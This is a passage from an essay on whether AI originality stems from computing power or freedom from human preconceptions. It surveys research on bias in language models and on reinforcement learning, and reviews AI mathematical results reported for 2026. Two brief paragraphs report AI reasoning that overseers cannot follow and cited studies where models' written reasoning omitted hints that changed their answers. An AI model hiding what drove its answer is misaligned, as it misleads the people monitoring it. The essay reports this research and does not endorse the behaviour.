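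*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev. Jev solved three trick puzzles that many people get wrong, but describing outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave to a risky option by 34 points. When the researchers edited the framing scenario, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, whatever the wording. Perhaps the original scenario is so famous that it often appears in training text with people's usual answers, whereas Kraishan's management scenarios are less familiar.

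Small choices by experimenters can also change the results, so any single figure for a model's bias reflects one way of running the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran an anchoring test in 2,430 versions, varying features such as the model, the question and how the anchor appeared, to demonstrate that researchers could reach different conclusions about whether models anchor at all. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

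### Preferring to do nothing

People often judge it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow equal harm by doing nothing. Psychologists call this *omission bias*. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found it to be stronger in language models than in people.

Their first study compared models with 285 people, a representative sample of Americans, on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but in moral dilemmas they usually endorsed inaction. A second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias and a tendency to answer "no", which made most models, unlike the people, reverse their advice when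 the question was phrased the opposite way. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

Cheung and colleagues then compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version trained only to predict text had neither, nor did a third version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. So the biases probably came from what the company and its users considered good behaviour in a chatbot. An assistant that hesitates to recommend drastic action may well get better ratings, even if it also hesitates when inaction is worse.

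*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias on a larger scale, with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and left it badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer painlessly if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to intervening in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second, so it is not following a consistent view about whether the deer should be killed.

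Eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of pairs, with an average of 30%. The researchers had picked scenarios on which moral theories disagree, and the average was about 17% on randomly chosen ones. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average from 30% to 14%, but the share of pairs in which they intervened both times rose from 6% to 14%, so the opposite inconsistency offset about half of the improvement.

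"No" always meant inaction in these pairs, so the test cannot separate omission bias from the simple tendency to say "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Some of the 55% may come from that tendency rather than from moral judgment.

### Which biases more computation should remove

A machine with more computing power should be less likely to make errors that people make because they cannot think for longer. But if people make an error because of what their culture has taught them, there is no reason to expect a machine that learns from the same culture to stop making it as the machine gets bigger.

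Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found roughly this division in *Behavioral Economics of AI* between questions about beliefs, such as how to update a forecast, and questions about preferences, such as whether to gamble. On ten questions about beliefs, Google's older Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two rational answers, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash gave five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ten. On six questions about preferences, Anthropic's models answered more like people as they improved. Claude 2 gave one human-like answer that broke the rules of rational choice, the small Claude 3 Haiku gave three and the larger Claude 3 Opus gave four.

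One of the preference questions needs almost no computation. People receive $1,000 and choose between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing. Most take the $500. When they instead receive $2,000 and choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing, most gamble. The two choices are the same: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. A larger model can certainly do this sum, so lack of computing power does not explain why it answers as people do. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is part of the reason. (The models date from 2023 and 2024.)

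Models also seem to learn stereotypes. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* measured stereotyping in Qwen3 models of different sizes. The average bias score was 0.22 for the model with 0.6 billion adjustable weights, 0.37 to 0.38 for those with 4 to 8 billion, and 0.34 for one with 32 billion. The smallest model was probably less biased because it had not learned the stereotypes properly.

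The cause of anchoring is less clear. On one account, people start from the number they have seen, adjust it and stop once the estimate seems acceptable, which is a kind of satisficing. If so, more thinking should weaken the effect. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and Kraishan recorded how many tokens of reasoning each answer used. None of the six biases reliably shrank as models reasoned for longer, and reasoning models were no less biased overall than similar models that answered directly. Telling models to repeat the number before answering lowered anchoring slightly in all five scenarios, though this could be chance. However, the range of reasoning lengths was limited, and the average was no more than about 3,400 tokens in any condition.

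These comparisons do not perfectly isolate the effect of computing power, because larger models usually also train on more text, and their developers may fine-tune them differently. Lee and colleagues found less omission bias in the larger version of each of three model families, but they warn against treating this as a general law because of these other differences. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites studies in which more reasoning reduced quick, intuitive errors. Some biases evidently shrink with more computing power, but Scherer's premise holds only if all or most of them do.

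### Models that resemble one another

If models learn from much the same writing, they should also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the similarity between a model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine words.

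These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request have to be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas scored above 0.8 because they answered the same request in a similar style. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request and style don't explain all of the similarity. How much of the effect remains depends on how similar people's answers would be, which *Artificial Hivemind* did not measure. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people on standard tests of creativity and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

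Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. Of these, 80.5% compared time to a river. To measure variety, they calculated an effective number of ideas,

exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of idea *i*. Three equally common ideas give 3. Among answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number was only 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

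Such outputs are easier to anticipate than Scherer's argument suggests. Someone who guesses that a model will compare time to a river will be right about four times in five, even without knowing which of the 15 models wrote the answer. Their exact wording varies much more, because the models draw each token at random.

Models also share mistakes. Two models that each pick a wrong answer at random on a four-option question will agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement when both models were wrong, and more between accurate models. In one collection of questions, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those, although no public information links the two models.

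An observer who has seen one model fail can therefore often guess how another will fail. But this similarity also makes a second model a weaker check on the first. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and a user takes the majority answer. The majority is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% if they always make the same errors.

### What reinforcement learning adds

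Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers pushes models away from human methods, because a correct answer is rewarded whether or not a person would have reached it the same way. Such rewards led AlphaGo Zero to abandon some human sequences of moves in Go, and many people expected language models to find new methods too.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned this. They compared models after such training with the base models, meaning the same models before it, and gave both many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem in a share *p* of its attempts has a chance of

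1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

of solving it at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt at each, the trained model scores 45% on average and the base model 3.5%. With 128 attempts, the trained model scores 50% and the base model about 96%.

The real models behaved somewhat like this. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics collection, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models had also given fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model choose its existing solutions more reliably but does not give it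 new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did add new methods.

A base model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. Of 25 school-level problems that the base model solved only rarely, 24 had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning. Xumeng Wen and colleagues checked the reasoning more systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), using another language model as the judge. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained model kept its lead on competition problems even with many attempts.

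In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of tasks, or curriculum, can also give a model abilities its starting model lacked.

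These results are compatible if the length and order of training matter. As with Layzell's oscillators, a model learns almost nothing from a task on which nearly every attempt scores zero. Training on easier problems can raise its success rate on harder ones until it begins to earn rewards on those too. Self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically, because the opponent is always about as strong as the player. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models with limited training, so their result is weak evidence about the much stronger models behind the mathematical results of 2026, covered in the next section.

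Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the trained model may surprise people. If the base model gives a solution only once in 500 attempts, hardly anyone testing it would have seen that solution. After training, it may be the model's usual answer. But developers could find it beforehand by running the base model many times and checking every answer. That would not work if training created solutions that the base model never produces.

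### Reasoning that people cannot read

Reading a model's written reasoning gives people another way to anticipate its answer, but a reward for correct answers is the same whether or not people can follow the steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it human examples of reasoning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the version meant for users, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

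*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 used ordinary English words, such as "disclaim" and "vantage", in ways that the researchers found difficult to interpret. A reader might take such a passage for nonsense when the words have some function for the model, or might look for a meaning where there is none, as Kasparov did with Deep Blue's rook move.

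Readable reasoning can also mislead people. Kraishan cites a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints that changed their answers. The hints appeared in the models' written reasoning in only a minority of cases. In the rest, a reader would have seen an orderly argument that left out the hint.

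## Mathematical results of 2026 as a test of the argument

In 2026, language models settled several mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. These results are a good test of Scherer's two causes, computing power and freedom from preconceptions, because mathematicians can usually say what they believed about a problem and what they tried. A checked proof also can't turn out to be a mistake, as a strange chess move can.

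If a false belief held people back, experts who drop it should be able to find the solution themselves, or at least follow it easily. If people instead lacked computing power, dropping the belief would make little difference. People may also have lacked knowledge, a possibility Scherer does not discuss. A model trains on far more mathematics than anyone could read, so it may connect fields even when few people know all of them well.

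### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because each point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by using longer distances on the grid. Each point has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Four of them lie straight along the grid lines, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the whole grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1 and gives about 6*n* pairs. A distance of √1105 gives 32 neighbours and about 16*n* pairs. But longer distances need a larger grid, because points near the edge lose some of their neighbours. With the best distance for each size of grid, the number of pairs is roughly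 *n* to the power

1 + *c*/log log *n*,

where *c* is a constant. The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed exponent above 1, even 1.000001, every large enough set of points would have fewer pairs than *n* to that power.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the proof and published a simpler version with their own comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

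The disproof generalises Erdős's grid. Mathematicians can treat each grid point as a Gaussian integer, a number *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes, including 5, 13 and 17, split into two Gaussian factors. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Since 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, a Gaussian integer at distance √1105 from zero contains one of the two factors of each of these primes. The three choices give eight numbers, and multiplying each by 1, −1, *i* or −*i* gives the 32 neighbours. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours but makes the distance longer.

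The Gaussian integers belong to a *number field*, a system of numbers that extends the fractions with solutions of a polynomial equation. Here the equation is *x*² + 1 = 0, so the field has degree 2. The model instead used a sequence of fields of increasing degree. In suitable fields, one ordinary prime splits into as many factors as the degree, so the same few primes give more choices as the degree grows. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, describes this as a reversal of Erdős's approach, which kept the field fixed and used more primes.

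A number in one of these fields corresponds to a point in a many-dimensional space. The proof projects the points in a limited region of this space onto a plane. It uses a type of field in which a number that has size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them, so many of the projected points are exactly one unit apart.

Let *f* be half the degree of the field. In the version by Alon and colleagues, the set has at most *B*ᶠ points and at least *A*ᶠ/2 pairs one unit apart, where *A* and *B* stay the same as *f* grows. If *A* is larger than *B*, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as the number of points to the power

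log *A* / log *B*,

which is a fixed number above 1. With *A* = 110 and *B* = 100, for instance, it would be about 1.02.

The hard part is keeping *A* larger than *B*. Not every combination of factors corresponds to a number in the field, and in many fields the points become too sparse as the degree grows. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published theory that provides infinite sequences of fields in which both problems stay manageable.

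The model's own proof gives no figure for the exponent. The simplified version gives about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture but is a tiny improvement in practice. At that exponent, the number of pairs reaches 2*n* only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. By the time of the announcement, Will Sawin, another of the nine, had raised the exponent to 1.014.

### Why people had missed it

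Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, lists four conditions that a good mathematician had to meet to find the construction:

1. spending a lot of time on the problem;
2. seriously trying to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős always believed it;
3. thinking it worthwhile to extend the original construction to other number fields;
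4. knowing class field theory, the area that includes the 1964 result, well enough to see that it provides the right fields.

If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four. The real proportion may have been smaller, because people who work on geometric puzzles are rarely experts in class field theory. Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, suspects that such specialisation has led mathematicians to miss some good results.

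Only the second condition clearly involves a preconception. The first and third depend largely on having time, and the fourth on knowledge. The model met the first condition because OpenAI gave it the problem in a collection of Erdős problems.

The belief that the conjecture was true held people back. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Melanie Matchett Wood argues that if experts like the nine had spent as long looking for a counterexample as they spent reading the model's, they would have found one. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group or have it work on this problem. If Wood is right, the main obstacles were this belief and the division of mathematics into specialities, not the limits of the human brain.

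This is easy to say afterwards, as Jacob Tsimerman points out. He had tried to find a counterexample using number fields whose degree stays below some limit. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out. So he gave up on that approach because it looked like a poor use of his time, not because he believed the conjecture.

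Sawin explains why it looked that way. The natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with one other fixed field and repeat Erdős's argument. This gives exactly Erdős's bound, whichever field one picks. An expert who tried a few fields would see no improvement, and so no reason to try an infinite sequence of them. It is usually sensible to abandon an idea when the first cases show no gain, but that rule failed here, and a system with more time can more easily keep going after such cases.

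The model probably also had preconceptions. Shankar read its written reasoning and found that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, not a proof. He attributes this to some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots, and "a predisposition to attempt constructions". Such a predisposition is a preconception too. It helped with this problem but would waste time on a true conjecture.

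Gowers proposes a way to measure how hard a proof is to find, by the hints that an expert would need. If the shortest useful series of hints is *k* bits long, and the expert then needs time *t* to complete the proof, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + *t*.

The first term is included because an expert without hints could try every possible sequence of *k* bits. For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests three hints: to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. The third hint came from Sawin, who doubted that even this would reduce the rest to an exercise.

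The first hint is a choice between two options, so it should count as one bit. Gowers adds that it gives more information to someone who finds it surprising. In information theory, a person who gave something a probability of *p* gains −log₂ *p* bits by learning that it is true. An expert who thought the conjecture had a 5% chance of being false would gain about 4.3 bits by learning that it is false. Raising *k* from 1 to 4.3 makes 2ᵏ about ten times as large.

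On this measure, Scherer's two causes can substitute for each other. A false belief makes the expert search ten times as long, but a machine with the same belief can make up for it with ten times the computing power. The finished proof alone therefore can't show which cause was responsible. Tsimerman's account and the model's written reasoning are better evidence, and they suggest that both causes contributed.

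Knowledge probably mattered at least as much. Gowers thinks the full series of hints would be fairly short because many of the ideas were already in the literature. The proof combines an argument resembling one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh with the theory from 1964 and later work on it. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related problem about distances brought surprising tools into the field, and Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed many more hints to find it.

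The model also made parts of the argument harder than necessary. It used many primes and carefully balanced their number against the growth of another quantity. After reading the proof, Sawin noticed that one prime was enough, and a theorem from a 2021 paper already provided infinitely many. The model apparently kept an argument that worked without looking for the simplest one.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

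The *Jacobian conjecture* concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using one polynomial to compute each entry. Near each point, such a map stretches, turns or squashes space, and the Jacobian determinant measures how much it changes volumes there. If the determinant is not zero, the map does not flatten the space near that point, so nearby points go to different places.

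The conjecture states that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so no two points, even distant ones, go to the same place. This is easy to prove for a single variable. The determinant is then the slope, and a polynomial with a constant non-zero slope is a straight line, which never takes the same value twice.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables on 20 July 2026, in a post on X that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as very casual. Anthropic's model Claude Fable had found it. With *u* = 1 + *xy* as an abbreviation, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*P*, *Q*, *R*), where

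*P* = *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)

*Q* = *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*R* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

Anyone can check by hand that two points have the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term with an *x* or *y* in it disappears and *u* is 1, so the image is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, and both *u* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2. This gives

*P* = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

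*Q* = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

*R* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The image is again (−1/4, 0, 0), and the point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also maps there. The determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes longer to work out. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

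In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains why a blind search would be unlikely to find such a map. The map has degree 7, so its determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must cancel to zero. Tao gives the number of equations as 1,299, but his formula comes to 1,329. He compares this number with the 120 free coefficients in a polynomial of degree 7. The map consists of three such polynomials, so it has 360 free coefficients, still far fewer than the number of equations they must satisfy.

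Some maps satisfy all the equations, such as the simple map (*x* + *y*⁷, *y*, *z*), but this one is reversible, so it is not a counterexample. Trying every possibility would be hopeless. Even if each of the 360 coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try, and Fable's would not be among them because its coefficients go up to 12.

The map looks much less miraculous once one knows the structure behind it. Tao starts with multiplication. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic, and most cubics are a product of three different linear factors. There are three ways to split such a cubic into a linear and a quadratic part, depending on which factor stands alone. Multiplication therefore has the two properties a counterexample needs. It sends three different pairs to the same cubic, but a small change to one pair can't turn it into another, because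 the factor that stands alone would have to jump from one root of the cubic to a different one.

The three points with the same image come from the cubic

*s*²*t* − *t*³/4 = *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2).

At each point, *x* equals the coefficient of *s* in the factor that stands alone, after suitable scaling. This coefficient is 0 for *t*, 1 for *s* − *t*/2, and −1 for the remaining factor.

A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, so getting down to three variables takes two further conditions. One keeps the linear factor from sharing a root with the quadratic, and the other fixes a coefficient of the cubic. With the right choice, three freely varying numbers can describe the pairs that meet both conditions. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation.

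This result counts against the simplest version of Scherer's explanation, in which a program just checks more possibilities than a person can. Fable must have narrowed the search somehow, perhaps with algebra it had learned from human mathematicians. Tao's account does not explain how, because mathematicians worked out the structure only after the announcement. There is also no good evidence that belief in the conjecture was the main obstacle.

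### The Unique Games proof and the other October results

Gowers at first misheard the news about the unit distance conjecture and thought the model had proved it. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying a lot of things, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of results that included many proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the collection covered 372 of about 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given its model. Only 78 of the 372, or 21%, were counterexamples.

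One of the proofs established the *Unique Games Conjecture*, which concerns a puzzle in which a player gives each of many objects one of a fixed number of colours. Each rule links two objects, and the colour of one determines what colour the other must be. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because the player can pick a colour for one object and follow the rules from there. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold together from those in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture implies that, for many practical problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is NP-hard too.

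Proofs in this area often represent each colour by a code, a long string of symbols with enough repetition that a test can detect errors by reading only a few of them. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes first impressions of the AI proof from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. She said the proof uses a completely new code, rather than the well-known long code or short code, and called its strange recursive construction "some alien craziness".

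This differs from the unit distance result, where the model mostly combined known theory. Doubt about the conjecture also cannot explain why people had not found a proof, because people who believed it had looked for years. According to Aaronson, Moshkovitz never doubted it, though many of her colleagues did. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof, so human research on the subject had not stalled.

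Researchers may also have had a subtler preconception, concentrating on codes that seemed natural to them. Moshkovitz still suspects that a proof based on a more natural code exists. If someone finds one, the model's strange construction will look more like one of several routes to the result than something only a machine could reach.

The other October results also vary in how well they matched what people believed. In 2007, Aaronson and a colleague asked whether a certain way of building quantum operations always works. The model proved that it does, although most experts had expected the opposite. Another proof showed that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, which hardly anyone had seriously doubted.

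The amount of computation behind each result was modest. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that it took between one and 20 million tokens. By Griffiths's conversion from tokens to speech, that is between about five days and three months of continuous talking. A mathematician may well spend longer than that on one hard problem. (Tokens of reasoning and hours of human thought are not really comparable, so this shows only that the amounts are not wildly different.)

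Computing power may have mattered more because it let the model try so many problems. Litt observed in May that people choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best independent results from AI had come from working through lists of problems and solving some. In October, the model failed on about nine problems in ten. The published results come from the problems that happened to suit its particular strengths, so they make the model look more different from people than a random sample of its work would.

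### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version. The number of primes up to *n* is close to the number expected if each whole number *x* had an independent chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the difference never grows much faster than √*n*. For *n* = 1,000,000, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference is 129, while √*n* is 1,000.

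On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. The same work also proves a more general hypothesis about related functions.

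Williams (2026) observes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. Freedom from false belief therefore contributed nothing, at least to the conclusion. Mathematicians could predict the result, but not the steps of the proof or its date. Tao had recently speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050.

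The proof depends on a single hard estimate about sums over prime numbers, from which fairly well-understood methods derive the hypothesis. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the estimate for primes around *x* uses a chain of about √*x* theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For primes around a million, the chain has about 1,000 lifts.

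According to Alpöge, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he and Claude had been combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then proposed that the chain should have length √*x*, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

Like the number fields of ever higher degree, this chain grows without limit. Tsimerman suggested in May, when commenting on the unit distance problem, that AI systems may be able to explore such constructions for longer than people can without getting overwhelmed. This seems to fit the present proof too. If so, people lacked the ability to keep track of a very large argument, which is closer to computing power than to freedom from habit.

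The proof also required very broad knowledge. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. It is too early to say how much of the proof is new. Alpöge describes some of its starting ideas as new, and the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to new ideas that mathematicians still have to explain. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) doubts that the result is especially innovative. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to judge.

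### Human guidance and readability

People contributed very different amounts to these results, and can read some of the proofs much more easily than others.

| Result | Human guidance in finding it | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | None beyond the problem itself | A proof of a few pages |
| Jacobian | A mathematician prompted the question | A map of three polynomials |
| Unique Games | Probably a single prompt | A paper that a leading expert found unreadable without AI |
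| Riemann | Weeks of work with an expert | An unfinished guide of 265 pages |

The unit distance model produced its proof in one go, and people then used Codex, an OpenAI tool, to improve the writing. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. For the Jacobian map, Ramos and colleagues report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, but this doesn't show how much either of them guided Fable afterwards. Most of the October results took a single prompt each, according to an article that Torres summarises. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, so it is hard to tell how much help the prompts contained.

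The Riemann proof had by far the most guidance. Marcus argues that current AI could not have found it alone and that Alpöge drove the process over several months. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz describes it, covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Marcus may be right that AI could not have found the proof alone, but this is untested, because nobody has reported giving Claude the problem without an expert. Alpöge also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

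Alpöge's part in the work complicates Scherer's argument. Alpöge chose a simpler problem to imitate because experience suggested it was the right one, and this human rule of thumb seems to have helped the machine by directing its search. In the unit distance case, a human rule of thumb had kept experts away from the solution. Whether a machine benefits from ignoring such rules therefore depends on the problem.

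When experts can easily follow a proof they had not found, that is some evidence that they had the necessary ability but had looked in the wrong place. Litt needed little time to convince himself that the unit distance proof was correct, and Victor Wang notes that someone with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory could follow the short version. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's moves were in a similar position.

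The difficulty of reading a proof is much weaker evidence that people could not have found it, because the proof may just be badly written. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper scattered its claims, cited irrelevant work and used earlier results without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. She had to ask OpenAI's model Astra to assemble a clear statement of one part of the argument from pieces throughout the paper.

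The Riemann proof was even less readable when it first appeared. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Alpöge released no ordinary paper, explaining that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages.

But the length of a proof in Lean is a poor measure of its difficulty. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that AI agents produced some 13 million lines when they translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code a computer could check. People had found and understood that proof decades earlier. And by 25 November, one version of the Riemann proof had 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

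Even 76,000 lines of code do not explain the result. Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a guide to the original version for human readers. The guide's draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright. It refers readers to the Lean code for some of the missing steps. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.

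## Whether machine originality is an illusion

Scherer's remark that machine creativity is "something of an illusion" belongs to a debate older than the electronic computer. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform (reprinted in *Ada Lovelace*, 2012).

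She did expect the machine to affect science indirectly. In a longer passage quoted in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*, she wrote that people would have to rearrange their formulas to suit the machine, and that this would give them new insight into the subjects. On this view, any new ideas come from the people preparing the work.

### Turing's replies to Lovelace

Turing (1950) agreed that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, but observed that this did not prove Babbage's Analytical Engine incapable of it. With enough storage and speed, the engine could have imitated any other digital machine, so if any digital machine can originate something, the engine could have too.

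Turing then considered two other versions of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that people cannot be certain their own work is really new either, since it may have come from what they were taught or from following well-known principles.

The other version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise people. Turing answered that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry or not at all. He anticipated the reply that such surprises come from a creative act in the observer's mind, so the machine deserves no credit. But finding a person or a book surprising takes the same mental act, so a critic who argues this way must also deny credit to the book's author.

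Turing thought the objection that machines cannot surprise us rested on a mistaken assumption, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody who has read them knows the best first move.

However, Lovelace wrote about originating things, not about surprising people. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* calls Turing's change of question peculiar. Turing's own article illustrates the difference. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to use its earlier replies to predict its replies to untried numbers. Every reply would be unexpected, but hardly anyone would call the program original, so surprise is not enough for originality.

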